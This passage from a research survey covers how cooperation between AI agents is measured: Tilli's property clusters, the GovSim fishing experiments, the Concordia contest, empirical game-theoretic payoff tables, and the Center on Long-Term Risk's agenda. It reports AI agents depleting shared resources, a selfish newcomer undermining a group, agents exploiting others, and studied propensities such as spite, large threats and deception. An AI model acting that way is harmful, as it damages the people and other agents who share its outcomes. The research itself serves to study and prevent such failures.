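She groups the properties into five clusters, based on a 2025 workshop. The table gives one property from each cluster, with an example of how it might affect a situation discussed above.

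| Cluster | Example of a property | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Preferring to end up better off than others | An agent rejects a contract that benefits it because its counterpart would gain more |
| Modelling itself and others | Assumptions about unknown agents | An agent that expects strangers to defect hunts the hare in Stag Hunt |
| Communication and commitments | Keeping commitments even at a cost | A rising power can credibly promise to share a prize tomorrow |
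| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Punishing agents that wrong a third party | Defection stops paying even when the victim can't retaliate |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Searching for Pareto improvements | Two agents find delivery terms that are better for both |

Researchers can begin by calculating how some properties of agents would affect cooperation. Suppose that both players in the earlier Stag Hunt care about their own payoff minus half of the other player's. Mutual cooperation, which gave each player 3, is now worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector's payoff stays at 2 and the cooperator's falls from 0 to −1. Mutual defection is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to each player. The game has become a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the other player does. Defecting is better in this way whenever the players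 subtract more than a third of each other's payoff. This conclusion applies to any agents with such preferences, including future ones, but only measurement can show whether a particular agent has them.

Testing one property at a time also makes it easier to use many different tasks, so a result does not depend on one game or wording. Tilli expects researchers can sometimes make these tasks harder to recognise as tests than a full simulated dilemma. Researchers still have to check that a low score does not simply reflect poor strategic ability.

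Her list does not sort properties into good and bad, since an agent that can make credible commitments can make believable threats as well as promises. Many properties can be studied either as a capability (what an agent can do) or as a propensity (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive others but rarely do so. Tilli thinks the propensities of current models come mainly from fine-tuning them to be helpful and harmless, and probably reveal little about future agents trained for other purposes. She considers it more useful to track how the properties change as agents become more goal-directed and harder to exploit.

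### Universalisation in a fishing game

One property researchers have studied is universalisation, the habit of asking "What if everybody does that?" before acting. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested its effect in GovSim, a simulation of groups that share a resource. In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see what the others caught and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses permanently.

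If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so each can catch 120 tons over the 12 months of the game. If each catches 12 tons, 40 remain and grow to 80. The same catch next month leaves 20, which grow to 40. The agents catch those last 40 tons in the third month, which brings their average total to 32 tons each.

Overfishing can still benefit an individual. Suppose one agent catches 20 tons while the others catch 10 each, and next month everyone limits their catch so the lake can recover. The lake then holds 80 tons, of which 50 must remain, so each agent can catch only 6. Over the two months, the agent that overfished gets 26 tons instead of 20, while each of the others gets 16, and the group loses 10 tons in total.

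Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen models from 2024 or earlier through this game and two equivalent ones about grazing and pollution. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. The researchers then added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, groups then survived four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units, out of a possible 120.

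The evidence that universalisation helps is weaker than it looks, because the added sentence also gave agents the largest safe catch. Many of the models were bad at calculating this number, so being given it may have helped them more than thinking about what would happen if everyone did the same. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some agents only the number and others only the question.

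For the second step, researchers would measure how often an agent asks the question without a reminder, using many different shared resources and wordings. Piatti and colleagues measured some related skills, with 150 problems for each. In one test, a model had to estimate how much the others would take and work out the safe catch from that. Scores on this test explained 82% of the variation in survival time between models. But models that do well on one reasoning test usually do well on others, so the correlation does not show that this skill prevented overfishing.

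The effect of a property can also depend on the rest of the group. When the researchers added a selfish newcomer to four GPT-4o agents that had been fishing together for three months, the share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the original agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less. So a property that keeps a lake healthy among similar agents may not be enough when a different kind of agent arrives. Researchers still use the simulation, for example to study self-governance in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026).

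For example, decision theory already supplies the first step by predicting when evidential and causal reasoners will cooperate with agents like themselves. For the second step, Tilli cites Oesterheld and colleagues' dataset of questions about decision-theoretic reasoning, which researchers can put to language models. But a model's answers may not match its actions, as happened with GPT-4's predictions of an opponent's moves.

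Tilli's main doubt about her proposal is that the results may depend heavily on how researchers define each property. If they misunderstand or overlook an important one, their earlier work could become obsolete. In the fishing experiment, for example, if agents benefited mainly from knowing the safe catch, a test of moral reasoning would be a poor guide to which later systems will preserve a lake. Tilli therefore still sees a role for simulations of whole scenarios, which researchers would use to check outcomes they had already predicted from the agents' measured properties.

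### Unfamiliar partners and settings

Another approach keeps the whole interaction but tests agents in situations their designers have not seen. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest of this kind, held in 2024. Contestants wrote code around a language model to handle tasks such as memory and calculation, but they did not supply the model itself, so a team with more money could not win by using a stronger one.

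The agents played in text-based simulations run by a game master, another program that decided what happened after each action. There were five settings:

- friends choosing a pub
- buyers and sellers haggling
- communities forming a state
- workers deciding on collective action
- contestants on a reality show

Contestants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on new ones with partners the contestants had not seen. The top five agents then played one another in a final round.

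Each setting had two versions. In the resident version, most players were copies of the tested agent, and a few followed a different strategy, such as stubbornness or unconditional kindness. This showed whether the agent's way of cooperating could survive newcomers, as in the GovSim test with a selfish fisherman. In the visitor version, the tested agent was in the minority and had to adapt to the others' habits. An agent that cooperates only with its own copies could do well in the first version and badly in the second.

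Some agents had moderate success in negotiation but struggled when they had to persuade others or enforce norms. Because the contest varied the partners and scenarios, these results are less likely than results from a single game to depend on a particular partner or scenario. They may still not apply to later models, which could be better at persuasion.

The organisers chose scenarios in which an agent does well only if it finds opportunities for mutual gain. This let them score cooperation without comparing different players' welfare, but it left out situations where an agent can gain by exploiting others. Contestants also knew the scoring rule and designed their agents accordingly. The contest is therefore a better test of whether agents can cooperate than of whether they would do so against their own interest.

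### Payoff tables from observed play

In **empirical game-theoretic analysis**, researchers have agents play one another many times, record the average payoffs in a table, and treat the choice of agent as a move in a larger game. Leibo and colleagues built their payoff tables for Gathering and Wolfpack this way. The method does not require researchers to identify the properties behind an agent's behaviour.

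Suppose that two firms each choose one of three negotiating agents. The first agent is generous, the second is tough, and the third is reciprocal, meaning that it cooperates with partners that cooperate. The table shows a firm's average profit from each pairing, using invented figures:

| Firm's agent | Other firm uses generous | Other firm uses tough | Other firm uses reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
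| Generous | 60 | 30 | 58 |
| Tough | 70 | 40 | 45 |
| Reciprocal | 58 | 35 | 60 |

If the generous and tough agents were the only options, both firms would choose the tough one, because it earns 10 more than the generous one against either opponent. Each firm would then earn 40, although each would earn 60 if both chose the generous agent. Testing each agent only with its own copy would hide this incentive to choose the tough agent, because the generous agent does much better in that test.

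The reciprocal agent adds a second equilibrium, in which both firms use it. If the other firm uses the reciprocal agent, a firm earns 60 by doing the same, 58 with the generous agent and 45 with the tough one. But if the other firm uses the tough agent, the best reply is still the tough agent, so the firms could stay at 40 each. A firm that expects the other to use either the reciprocal or the tough agent does better with the reciprocal one if the probability of meeting a reciprocal agent is above 25%.

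This analysis works even for agents that misread payoffs or respond to odd details of the prompt, because the table records what they actually earned. It assumes less about the AI systems because it requires the firms that choose the agents to be rational, rather than the agents themselves. But the firms still have to know the table or learn it from experience.

The averages also have to be precise enough to identify the equilibria. If each has a standard error of 5, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 7. The gap of 5 between the tough and reciprocal agents' averages against a tough agent could then easily be due to chance, so the bad equilibrium might not exist.

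These equilibria hold only while the set of agents stays the same. The reciprocal agent created the good equilibrium, and a new agent that exploits the reciprocal one could remove it. Updating the table for a new agent takes fairly little work, because ten agents require 55 pairings, counting each agent's games with its own copy, and an eleventh adds only 11. But if the firms bargain over something new or under different rules, researchers have to measure all the pairings again.

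### What can carry over to later systems

In 2020, Clifton gave two reasons why experiments on existing AI might help with far more advanced systems, even if their architectures are quite different. Some features of deep learning may persist, in which case the findings could apply directly. If they don't, the experiments can still lay the groundwork for studying cooperation failures in later systems.

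So far, there is better evidence for the second reason. Many cooperation experiments at the time used agents that learned a game only from rewards, while recent experiments use language models already trained on text about human negotiation. Both kinds of agent use deep learning, but we can predict little about how a language model will bargain from how aggressively the earlier agents behaved when apples were scarce. The methods have lasted longer than the results. For example, Smith and colleagues based their contest on Melting Pot, an earlier contest that tested reward-trained agents with unfamiliar partners.

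The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Clifton's agenda, set out its later plans for experiments in June 2024. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposes measuring properties that would make AI systems more likely to cause extreme suffering during a conflict, such as spite, a tendency to make large threats, and a willingness to take risks with resources. The approach resembles Tilli's but concentrates on the worst outcomes.

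Some of these properties are hard to separate from useful ones. Punishing defectors can protect cooperation, but punishing them far too harshly can turn a small dispute into a destructive one. Taylor therefore wants to know whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive. If it does, developers could make conflicts worse by trying to protect their agents.

Researchers cannot simulate a conflict between powerful AI systems realistically enough to check whether a measure predicts what would happen in one. Taylor suggests that they instead check whether the measure predicts behaviour across contexts they can observe. They can also change the test's wording slightly, compare different measures of the same property, and repeat the test on models of different sizes. A measure that fails these checks is unlikely to work for later systems, but passing them does not guarantee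 that it will.

One project described in the agenda tests how far behaviour learned in one setting carries over to others. Maxime Riché fine-tuned models to act selfishly and rationally in settings such as a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where this means defecting. He then tested them in settings where a rational, selfish agent may cooperate. A model that learned to pursue its own interest and one that learned simply to defect would both defect in the original game, but only the first should cooperate when doing so benefits it.

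Taylor is fairly uncertain whether methods or findings from current models will transfer to much more advanced ones. She expects more of the value to come from building researchers' skills and their understanding of the problem, which would still be useful if the Center changed direction. The Center's *2025 Plans* (Taylor and Cook, 2025) followed this reasoning, and the main focus for the year was expertise and working relationships with AI companies, government institutes and other safety researchers.
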